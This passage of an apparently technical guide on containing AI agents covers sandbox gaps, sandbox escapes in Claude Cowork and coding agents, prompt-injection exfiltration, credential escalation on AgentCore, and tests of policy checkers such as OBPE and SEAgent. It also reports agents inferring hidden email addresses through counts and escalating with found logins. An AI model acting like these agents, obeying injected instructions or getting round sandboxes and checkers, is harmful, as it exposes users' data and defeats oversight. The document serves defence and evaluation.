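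Claude Code's sandbox is still opt-in, and a setting controls whether failed commands can run outside it. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments). To cover those too, Anthropic recommends running the entire harness inside a sandbox or container.

### What a sandbox enforces, and why people relax it

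A sandbox restricts what a command can do, regardless of how the command is written. When a program tries to open a file or a network connection, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the attempt against the sandbox's limits. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, any program a command starts inherits the same limits, so hiding one script inside another doesn't bypass them.

But ordinary work, such as running tests or building software, often needs something outside those limits. As Zhong and colleagues explain, the usual Linux tools make it hard to grant one more permission while a command is running. Bubblewrap and Docker fix the set of visible files when a program starts, and Landlock lets a running program give up access but never regain it. A harness therefore has to restart the command with either a wider sandbox or none, and using none takes less effort.

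The program that chooses whether to apply the sandbox is a target. In Claude Code, it makes that choice for each command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get the program to run a command outside the sandbox. It is safer to turn off the fallback that allows unsandboxed commands and have an administrator add any missing folder a command needs to the sandbox, using a settings file that the agent can't write to.

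### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Within the sandbox, the agent can still delete any file it may write to, use any credential it may read, and misuse any network destination the company has approved. In one case, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needed them to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of approved destinations.

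Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's token. Anthropic now advises treating an approved domain as permission to use every function available there. If the support agent had been able to contact the company's payment provider to look up an invoice, it might also have been able to request a refund from the same address. Claude Code's network filter has a similar limit. Anthropic says the filter checks the name of the site but doesn't read encrypted traffic.

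Programs outside the sandbox can also act on what the agent writes inside it. Cohen and colleagues at the security firm Pillar found seven ways to cross the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or acted on its contents.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
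| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers | Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac left some system features reachable | Block everything by default and add what the work needs |
| Project settings could start programs | Cursor ran commands from a hook file that the agent could edit | Make such files read-only, or run their commands in the same sandbox |
| An extension trusted a program stored in the project | Cursor's Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had altered | Don't run programs from the project automatically |
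| A powerful local service accepted the agent's requests | Docker, which runs containers, could do work that the agent's sandbox would have blocked | Cut off the agent's access to the service |

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google rated both reported Antigravity flaws as hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

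A coding agent's job is to write code that other programs will run, so Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". The danger comes from running that code before anyone has reviewed it. YoloFS reduces this danger by staging the agent's changes and leaving the real disk unchanged until the user commits, so an extension running outside YoloFS wouldn't find the agent's altered copy of Python. The user still has to notice the altered file in the final review.

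### Credentials within the agent's reach

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack that tricks an employee instead of the agent. The researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a prompt that resembled routine setup instructions. One of the steps was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a monitor comparing the agent's actions with what the user had asked for would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

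Credentials are best kept outside the agent's environment. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork keeps the user's logins in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. The company can revoke the token without affecting the user's own login.

Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, puts credentials closer to the agent. Each agent or tool runs in its own small virtual machine, and the customer can attach a role, a set of permissions in the customer's Amazon account. The virtual machine gets temporary credentials for that role from an internal service. Any code running in the machine can also request these credentials, according to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

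*AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by the security firm BeyondTrust, describes how a person with one permission, to run shell commands in an agent's virtual machine, could obtain the credentials for the agent's role. The commands run as root and bypass the agent, the model and any guardrails. An employee with few rights could therefore gain all of the agent's rights, which is a classic case of vertical escalation. Training the model would not prevent this, because the model never receives the request.

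BeyondTrust and AWS recommend several repairs:

- Attach no role to a code interpreter or browser that doesn't need Amazon's services. The virtual machine then has no credentials to lose. Full agents on AgentCore must have a role, so this works only for those two tools.
- Give every other role only the permissions its job needs, and never more than the people who can start the agent already have.
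- Restrict the permission to run commands to a short list of accounts. Amazon's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes it, so some people may have it by accident.
- Turn on detailed logging. Amazon's default audit trail records the creation of an agent but not who later runs commands in its virtual machine. A separate default log keeps the text of commands run on full agents, but a code interpreter has no such log until the customer sets one up.

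The same researchers found that even a package name could provide access to these credentials. A helper function in Amazon's software for AgentCore pasted the names of Python packages into a shell command. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden text. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, explains that the repair replaced the list with a pattern for valid names, but one part of the pattern accepted almost anything. The next repair, in version 1.18.1, tightened the pattern and quoted each name so that the shell would treat it as plain text.

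AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass model-generated package names to the function. In both cases the injected commands stayed inside the sandbox, so an attacker could reach credentials only if the customer had attached a role.

### Settings and policy files

A harness can also act on hostile settings before any check begins. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the file as it started, so the hook ran before the user was asked whether to trust the folder. The fix was to read a project's settings only after the user accepts.

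After startup, the agent must not be able to change the rules either. Among the failures of tamper resistance, Christodorescu and colleagues list an attack that ended with Amp, a coding agent, running arbitrary commands. On Linux, Codex now makes its settings folder read-only, even inside a project where the agent may write. A settings folder that doesn't exist yet needs the same protection, or the agent could create it and write the rules itself.

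A file needs protection on every route the agent can take to it. Cowork resolves shortcuts before it checks a path, because a shortcut inside an approved folder could otherwise lead to a file outside it. An administrator can also mark a folder read-only for Cowork, but Anthropic warns that this does not stop changes in Code sessions. An audit that tested only Cowork would therefore wrongly record writes to that folder as blocked.

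### Subagents and MCP servers

An agent may be able to get past its own limits by starting or editing another agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that on Google's AI platform, one edit permission was enough for a compromised agent to take over every other agent in the same project. To prevent this, the company should withhold permission to edit other agents, and the harness should enforce

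$$\text{Auth}(\text{subagent}) \subseteq \text{Auth}(\text{parent}),$$

where Auth is the set of actions an agent may take. The parent shouldn't choose these permissions by writing them into its request, since an attacker who controls the parent would then choose them.

A subagent can also pass harmful content back to the main agent. A harness may use a subagent to read an untrusted web page and return only the facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. Anthropic points out that this backfires if the main agent trusts the subagent's summary more than it would have trusted the page.

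MCP servers create another gap because their code may run outside the agent's sandbox. Cowork originally ran local servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out, partly because updates to the virtual machine broke them and partly because some needed to work with programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like other software the user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. A company that relies on Cowork's virtual machine must therefore audit each local server separately.

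Approval rules may depend on how an MCP server labels its own tools. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before using an MCP tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This handles contradictory labels well, but a destructive tool labeled only as read-only could avoid that rule. MCP servers can also supply documents and prompt templates, which a checker that intercepts only tool calls will miss. A company using such a checker should block every kind of MCP message that the checker can't interpret.

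### When the sandbox itself fails

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could get out of its virtual machine on a Mac and read and write the user's files, including login keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the virtual machine had read and write access to the Mac's entire disk. Only the machine's root account was supposed to be able to use that access, but a flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary account inside the machine become root.

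The Linux kernel's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, though later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. People who run it locally remain exposed unless they restrict its settings, mainly by limiting which folders the virtual machine can access.

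In May, Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and a settings folder on the host were visible inside the machine. That may have been true for an ordinary account, but the rest of the host's disk was still connected. In the audit's terms, the path to the user's files was denied when it could have been absent. If Cowork had shared only the chosen folder, an agent that became root would have gained little.

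Anthropic also argues that well-tested components such as hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, are safer than anything a company builds itself. Its own experience supports this, since the network filter that let files out was custom-built. But the escape shows that well-tested software has flaws too, so a company should use it but patch it quickly and keep valuable data away from it.

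An attacker might also replace the sandbox before it starts. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* reports that several versions of Cowork checked only that the virtual machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker. A program already running under the user's account could alter the image. The remedy is to compare the image's fingerprint with a trusted value immediately before each start.

### The support agent's completed audit

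For the support agent, the company runs the harness in a virtual machine with no shared folders, no cloud role and no shell. The network allows connections only to the model's provider, the read-only interface and the checker. The checker runs on another machine under a different account. The agent's token lets it submit requests to the checker, but doesn't work anywhere else.

These choices remove six of the 14 paths below, which leaves fewer denials to maintain. Another six paths are denied, and theirs are the rows to recheck most often, because a new permission or a software flaw could open any of these paths.

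| Path to the protected state | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request a ticket change through the action interface | Checked | The checker allows only named actions and holds the credential that can write |
| Ask the billing agent for a refund | Checked | The request goes through the billing agent's checker, which uses the rights of the employee who started the task |
| Write through the read-only database account | Denied | The account has no write rights and can call only reviewed functions |
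| Run a shell command or script | Absent | The harness has no tool for either |
| Use the database password that allows writing | Absent | The password is only on the checker's machine |
| Obtain cloud credentials from the virtual machine | Absent | The company attached no role |
| Use a password or link found in a ticket | Denied | The network blocks other destinations, and the approved ones do not accept customers' logins |
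| Change the agent's settings or the checker's rules | Denied | Both are on storage that the agent's account can't write to |
| Leave a file for another program to run | Absent | The virtual machine shares no folders, and the company deletes its disk after each task |
| Plant a false memory for a later task | Absent | The company has turned off saved memory |
| Start a subagent or edit another agent | Absent | The harness has no tool for either |
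| Use a new or altered MCP server | Denied | The harness accepts only reviewed servers at fixed versions |
| Approve its own staged change | Denied | Approval requires an employee's login on a separate device |
| Break out of the virtual machine | Denied | The hypervisor blocks it, and the host holds no database credentials |

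## Testing whether the defence holds

The audit of the support agent sorted 14 paths, but only on paper. The company should try all of them before it relies on the result, then run the agent on realistic tasks and measure three things:

- forbidden changes that reached the backend, meaning the ticket system or database behind the checker
- protected data that reached the model, whether or not the agent repeated it
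- useful work that the agent completed, since an agent that can do nothing would score perfectly on the other two

### Testing the checker and testing the policy

A checker can follow its policy exactly and still allow harm if the policy permits too much. The company therefore needs separate tests for the checker and the policy.

Conformance tests of the checker need no language model. A tester sends requests to the checker and compares its decisions, forwarded requests and filtered replies with what the policy requires. To test the policy itself, someone has to list the harms the company wants to avoid, preferably without looking at the rules, and see whether any of them happen when agents do real work.

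Millstone and colleagues did both for OBPE, their checker that combines an owner's policy with a stricter one for each agent. Their conformance tests covered 25 requirements in 352 combinations. They also put 25 deliberate faults in the code to see whether the tests would detect them. Two of the faults did not change the checker's behaviour, and the tests detected the other 23. The tests did not cover the fault that broadened some searches in the imitation ticket system, because that system was behind the checker.

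### What OBPE prevented

The second experiment used 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow. Every run began with a fresh copy of the data, so the researchers could record exactly what reached the model and what changed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini in 17 combinations of model and setup, with three runs per task:

$$71 \times 17 \times 3 = 3{,}621.$$

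All four models ran in three main setups. In the first, the agent's prompt contained only a short description of its role and tools. The second added six rules about handling data, and the third kept those rules and added OBPE.

A run counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change reached the backend. Ordinary code checked the records for these failures, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had done its job.

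| Share of runs | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change reached the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

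The rules in the prompt mostly changed the agents' final answers. Exact leaks in those answers fell by seven eighths, but protected data reached the model almost as often as before. A company that tested its agent by reading only the answers would have greatly overestimated the prompt's effect.

OBPE stopped every forbidden change and kept all the protected data from the model. The raw figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because the 71 tasks came from only 35 scenarios and one scenario supplied 12 of them. When the researchers corrected for this by giving each scenario equal weight, the reduction in security failures was 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This estimate hardly changed when they excluded the runs with the faulty search, and it was still 33.8 points under the least favourable assumption about unfinished runs.

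Most of the protection came from filtering replies. In a separate comparison on Sonnet, 46.7 per cent of runs had no security failures when the only controls were on which calls and records to allow. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4 per cent. Masking other fields and limiting which ones the agent could write raised it to 88.6 per cent, and masking passwords and similar text raised it to 100 per cent. A company that checks requests but returns whole records would miss much of the benefit.

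### Why agents completed less work

The share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, partly because of how the researchers scored refusals. The policy required OBPE to deny a call in ten tasks and hold one for approval in two. The scoring treated the forbidden or held operation as work the agent should have finished, so agents fulfilled none of these 12 tasks. They fulfilled 90.0 per cent of the five tasks that needed no intervention and 71.7 per cent of the 54 in which OBPE narrowed a request or filtered a reply. Together, these give

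$$\frac{5 \times 90.0\% + 54 \times 71.7\% + 12 \times 0\%}{71} \approx 60.9\%.$$

The 12 blocked tasks make up 17 per cent of the set, so they could account for most of the 18-point drop. The row for allowed work done safely is fairer to OBPE because it does not count jobs as successes if the other agents broke the rules to finish them. That rate rose from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent, or by 21.8 points when each scenario has equal weight.

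Neither figure predicts how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy should act, and five harmless tasks are far too few to measure false refusals. Most of the support agent's requests should be harmless, so the company has to measure for itself how often OBPE obstructs them.

### A persistent attacker and a late reviewer

In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that could change its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with only the prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. The attacker didn't know OBPE's policy and didn't look for flaws in the code that translates tool calls for the checker. These runs are good evidence that persuading an agent doesn't get past OBPE, but they don't test attacks on the checker itself.

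The researchers also tried a reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, that read each message from a Sonnet agent and could replace it. The agent had a security failure in 61.9 per cent of runs without the reviewer, 58.6 per cent with it, and none with OBPE instead. The reviewer couldn't have done well on this measure, because it acted only after the tools had returned their data and made their changes. It might still be useful for catching leaks in answers. But it sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals, and agents fulfilled fewer tasks with the reviewer (58.7 per cent) than with OBPE (66.2 per cent).

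The experiment ran entirely on simulated backends and left out several controls that matter for writes, such as sending a held call once someone approves it. The control that lowers a number in a request, which a company might use to cap refunds, ran only in artificial tests. Redpanda's production version has these controls, but the experiment provides no evidence about how well they work there. Redpanda employs the researchers and has an interest in the result. The researchers have released their transcripts and scoring code, so others can at least check the scores.

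### SEAgent's zero

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent, which tracks how information moves between agents and tools and blocks forbidden paths. They tested it on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. They used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools, to measure how well the agents did useful work.

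| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful data theft in InjecAgent | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through retrieved documents | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
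| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Not applicable | 5–18% | 0–5% |

IsolateGPT was almost as good as SEAgent at stopping attacks through tool results, but much worse at stopping those through retrieved documents. It also interfered with ordinary work, making fewer than half as many correct calls as an undefended agent on tasks with two tools. SEAgent stayed within about eight points of the undefended agent in every group. It scored slightly higher than the undefended agent in two groups, but this is probably noise, since blocking calls shouldn't make an agent better at choosing them.

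SEAgent appears to reduce accuracy more when its memory is switched on. It averaged 68.3 per cent for correct calls with memory on, compared with 73.0 per cent for the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues call this drop modest, but on two-tool tasks the score fell from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent. An agent that has to remember earlier requests would need that memory.

The researchers also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with several agents. The agents succeeded slightly more often with SEAgent on the travel tasks and clearly more often on the mortgage tasks. But the simulated tools lacked the details needed to label them, so the researchers enforced no rules. The improvement may come from SEAgent's memory, and the tests don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work between agents.

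### How far the zero carries over

SEAgent's rule on untrusted outside information blocks the kind of attack used in the benchmark, so the result of zero successful attacks nearly follows from the rules. As long as the labels are right, the test mainly confirms that the code works.

The labels may be wrong elsewhere. A model labelled the tools, and people then corrected the labels. On InjecAgent's tools, the model and the people agreed least about sensitivity. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, while people rated it as moderate. The rule ignores tools of low sensitivity, so it wouldn't have applied to this tool under the model's label.

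Both benchmarks also use fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injected text over six rounds, guided only by the success of earlier attempts. Against PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0 per cent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported attack success rates of up to 50 per cent against defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

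Defences that restrict tool calls or trace information generally held up better in Ma and colleagues' tests. They did not test SEAgent, but it works in a similar way. Rewording a message doesn't change where it came from, so an attacker would probably do better to look for a wrongly labelled tool.

A low attack success rate can also have nothing to do with the defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed. Any defence would have looked effective on that model, so a company should always run the same attacks with its defence switched off.

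The largest gap is that Ji and colleagues assume agents never escalate unless an attacker prompts them. Suppose an employee asks for a report, and the agent lacks access to a database but finds a login in a local file. If the agent has read nothing from an untrusted source during the task, SEAgent's published rules for untrusted information don't apply, and the agent could use the login by default. The zero attack rate therefore doesn't show that SEAgent would prevent unprompted escalations like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

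OBPE's results carry over better because the checker's decision doesn't depend on why an agent makes a request. In 51 of the tasks, agents without OBPE still often took in data they shouldn't have had, even with no adaptive attacker. However, neither experiment tested what an agent does when a checker blocks it and another route to the data is open.

### Working out what the filter removed

In four of the 1,065 runs with OBPE, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that OBPE had kept from the model. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the usual pattern for addresses at that domain, both of which it had seen. Some of these answers included the address while explaining that the agent wouldn't disclose it.

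In another run, OBPE hid the email field but let the agent search by it. The agent asked how many records had addresses containing "@partner", then "yara", then "singh". The counts were two, one and one, which suggested whose address was in the records. The code that scored security failures missed this leak because no exact value appeared, and only the judge models detected it.

Removing a value from a reply guarantees only that the reply doesn't contain it. A stronger guarantee, called noninterference, would require the agent's observations to be the same whatever the hidden value was. If $f(s)$ is everything the agent can observe when the system is in state $s$, then

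$$f(s_v) = f(s_{v'})$$

for any two states that differ only in whether the hidden value is $v$ or $v'$. The search breaks this rule, because changing the address changes the count. The guessed address doesn't break it. The agent would have made the same guess if the stored address had been different, so even perfect noninterference would not have prevented a correct guess.

Refusing to report small counts seems like an easy repair for the search, but Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 that someone can almost always get around it. Suppose the system refuses any count below five, and an attacker wants to know whether one particular French customer has an unpaid bill. The attacker can describe that customer as the only one in Lyon on the largest plan. Let $T$ be all the other French customers, and $U$ all French customers with an unpaid bill. The attacker asks for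 two large counts:

$$\text{count}(T \cup U) - \text{count}(T) = 120 - 119 = 1.$$

The difference is 1 if the customer has an unpaid bill and 0 otherwise. Each query is harmless by itself. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, therefore treat inference controls as separate from access controls. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) includes the same technique among attacks on databases that people query through a language model.

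Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, setting a minimum group size, or limiting queries based on what the agent has already asked, but they tested none of these. The support agent's fixed searches can avoid most of the problem because they accept only dates and statuses. The company's own filters can still use hidden fields, as long as the agent can't choose the conditions.

A guessed address needs a different remedy, because the company can't hide every name. It should ensure that knowing an address gives the agent no authority. The `email_customer` action already does this, because it takes no address from the agent.

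### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the chance of a forbidden change in each run is $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

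Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate with 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Ten a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | One a day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | One every ten days |

The company has to choose $n$ before it starts testing. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to agents' conversations, adds that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes. The company should also restart it when the model or harness changes. Running one task 3,000 times would also provide little evidence about other tasks.

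A run without forbidden changes is stronger evidence for a defence if the agent would probably have made one otherwise. There were no forbidden changes in about 830 completed runs with OBPE and the prompt rules, which suggests a rate of at most 0.4 per cent of runs. Agents without OBPE made forbidden changes in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so OBPE probably had about 45 chances to prevent one. Stopping all 45 rules out a miss rate above roughly 7 per cent of attempts. For a checker made of ordinary code, thorough conformance tests are better evidence than these runs.

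Even when tests show that the risk from one attempt is low, the risk from many attempts can be high. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step attack in which an agent has failed all ten of its attempts at each step. Under their assumptions, these results can support the claim that the chance of a complete attack stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at individual steps, if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support that claim for only ten attempts. OpenAI's agents kept some of their progress in notes they left for one another.

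### A test plan for the support agent

1. Build a copy of the ticket system with invented customers. Put a unique marker in every hidden field, so that a simple search of the model's input will find any leak. Save the database before and after each run and compare the two.
2. Test the checker without a model. Request every action on both French and German tickets, and include refunds and forbidden fields. Break some of the rules on purpose to confirm that the tests notice. Then try each denied path in the audit and confirm that the absent ones are missing.
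3. Run 300 different tasks based on ordinary past requests, with and without the checker. Compare how many the agent completes, and have someone read every refusal.
4. Write harder tasks that tempt the agent to overstep. Some should ask only for a summary, some should be impossible, and in others a tool should fail. Include requests such as "do whatever the customer asks", because injections work better when the user leaves the action open. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 43.3 per cent when the user had specified everything. Let the attacker revise its text after each failure.
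5. Set a limit for each kind of harm. For refunds, settings and German tickets, require 3,000 clean runs of the harder tasks, which would rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent on tasks like these. After any failure, repair the cause and start again from zero.
6. Count wrong changes to French tickets separately, because the checker allows them and they measure a weakness in the policy. If they happen in more than 1 per cent of runs, tie the agent's permissions to the employee's request before letting staff use it.

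## What enforcement costs to build and run

Before the company can test anything, it has to pay someone to write the policy and describe each tool precisely enough for the checker to act on. Someone must also revise the policy and descriptions when the ticket system changes. The 3,000 clean runs in the test plan take model time and an engineer's attention. After launch, the checker causes delays, outages and requests for review.

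### Describing the tools

A checker can filter a reply only if it has a description of the reply's contents. If the ticket tool returns a status, a phone number and a private note as one block of text, the checker can't reliably remove the phone number, because nothing marks where it begins. An output schema solves this by listing the fields in a reply and their types.

In a 2026 count cited by Millstone and colleagues, only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools, or 13 per cent, declared an output schema. The count comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The researchers searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars and screened them by hand, which left 100 servers. They excluded servers that generate their tool definitions while running. They then connected a small program to each server and recorded what the server advertised. Every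 tool had a name, a description and an input schema. MCP had no output schemas until a revision in June 2025, which probably explains much of the gap in output schemas.

The figure for all servers could be higher or lower than 13 per cent. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry and managed to start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 59 per cent had no safety labels such as `readOnlyHint`, compared with 42 per cent in a hand-picked set of well-known servers and 82 per cent in the 100 popular servers on GitHub. These results don't establish whether popular servers label their tools better or worse than most. Afsar did not count output schemas, so 13 per cent is only a rough estimate of how common they are, though the gap is large.

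Requests have fewer problems. Afsar found no serious error in any of the 2,766 input schemas, but most of OBPE's protection in testing came from filtering replies.

Millstone and colleagues give two remedies. The company can change the server so that it declares a schema, or it can put a program in front of the server that supplies one and keeps it accurate. Changing the server takes little work if the company owns the code. *Flama* (2026) describes a Python framework that derives the output schema from a function's declared return type, so a developer may only have to add that declaration. With someone else's hosted server, the company usually has to supply the schema itself. In August 2026, half the servers in Afsar's registry count were available only as hosted services.

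Software can generate some of the remaining code. *DADL* (2026) reports that AutoMCP, a system that builds MCP servers from machine-readable descriptions of web services, had a success rate of 76 per cent at first and 94.2 per cent after automatic repairs. But MCP leaves authorisation and the filtering of replies to each server, and a generated type only shows that a field holds text, so a person still has to decide whether that text is confidential.

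For each field, the company needs to answer four questions:

- May the agent see it?
- May the agent search by it?
- May the agent write to it?
- If the checker removes it from an update, does the stored value stay the same?

A ticket record with 30 fields would need 120 answers. If the checker hides every field by default and the agent needs only six, the company has to supply 24. Missing answers also disable controls. OBPE's code can drop a field from an update or lower a number in it, but neither control worked in the released version because the schemas for Jira and ServiceNow didn't record when those changes were safe.

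*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) acknowledges that a generic tool that runs any SQL needs no modelling of the business in advance and can handle unexpected questions. But the model and the checker then each have to work out how the database represents, say, an unpaid invoice. CaMeL also needs the modelling done in advance, since its design assumes tools with meaningful operations, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out.

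### Writing policies and keeping them current

The shell-command filters in coding harnesses give some idea of how large a rule set can become. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses and the code behind them.

| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 |
| Codex | 120 | 4,700 |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 |
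| OpenCode | 10 | 800 |
| Cursor | None | None |

Codex needs about 39 lines of code per rule, because the filter has to parse shell syntax before it can apply anything. Someone also has to revisit a rule whenever the command it covers gains a new option. Even so, the filters often predict incorrectly what a command will do. The counts show that writing rules for an interface that accepts any text takes a lot of work, though they don't measure the hours vendors spend on it.

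Rules for typed actions are much shorter. In one of Millstone and colleagues' examples, a rule of about a dozen lines holds any update to a critical issue until the on-call lead approves it. Besides the rule, the company has to build and maintain the proxy and the connector.

The connector's schema needs an owner because the policy's meaning depends on it. Suppose an agent may write to a ticket's `note` field, which only staff can read. The ticket team then redesigns its website and starts showing notes to customers. The field's name and type haven't changed, so every automated test passes, but the agent can now publish text to customers. Millstone and colleagues recommend naming owners, reviewing every change to a field or its meaning, and releasing the schema and policy together, with a way to roll both back.

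1. The ticket team must tell the schema's owner about any change to a field before releasing it.
2. The owner blocks writes to `note` until someone has reviewed the new meaning.
3. The data's owner decides whether agents may write to customers. If not, the company adds a separate field for internal notes.
4. The company releases the new schema and policy under one version number. If it has to undo the release, it restores both.
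5. The checker cancels any held request that someone approved under the old version.

Developers can easily forget to cancel held requests when the policy changes. OBPE's released code does not cancel them, though Redpanda's production version ties each approval to a policy version.

Some of the upkeep is ordinary debugging. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) attributes 16 reported issues to tools that developers had declared or registered incorrectly, and another seven to mismatched data formats. The amount of work depends heavily on which servers the company uses. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed the MCP registry for 89 days and found that the most active 5 per cent of servers produced 61 per cent of the changes. A company that pins its servers to reviewed versions can choose when to handle these changes, but it must still install security updates promptly.

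Progent reduces the work of writing policies by having a model draft one for each task. However, the model reads the tools' descriptions, some of which an attacker may control. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, added false instructions to about 40 per cent of the tools in a benchmark, including text meant to mislead the model that drafts Progent's policies. The attacks still succeeded fairly often. Someone therefore has to review tool descriptions as carefully as policy rules.

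### Delay and extra model use

Applying a rule takes almost no time. In the version of *Progent* from April 2025, Shi, He and colleagues measured an average of 13.25 seconds per task:

$$4.50 + 1.55 + 7.20 + 0.002 \approx 13.25.$$

The agent's own work took 4.50 seconds. Nearly all the added time came from using a model to write the first policy (1.55 seconds) and update it (7.20 seconds). Checking the calls took 0.002 seconds.

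Those timings are now out of date. In 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues tested Progent again, along with DRIFT, which also generates its own policies, and Tool-Guard, a defence they developed. Tool-Guard separates tools that may be influencing one another and has a model check each call. The tests used GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Running time, compared with no defence | Tokens for all tasks |
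|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.84 million |
| Progent | 1.2 times | 3.07 million |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 times | 1.22 million |
| DRIFT | 7.3 times | 3.45 million |

Tokens are the pieces of text that model providers charge for. Progent added little delay but used 3.7 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while Tool-Guard was slower but used far fewer. A company whose staff are waiting for answers might prefer Progent, and one that runs tasks overnight might prefer Tool-Guard. Progent's running time fell from almost three times the undefended agent's to 1.2 times, but the 2025 test used a larger model, GPT-4o, so Progent itself may not have become faster. Both models are old, so a company would need to measure the ratio on its own model.

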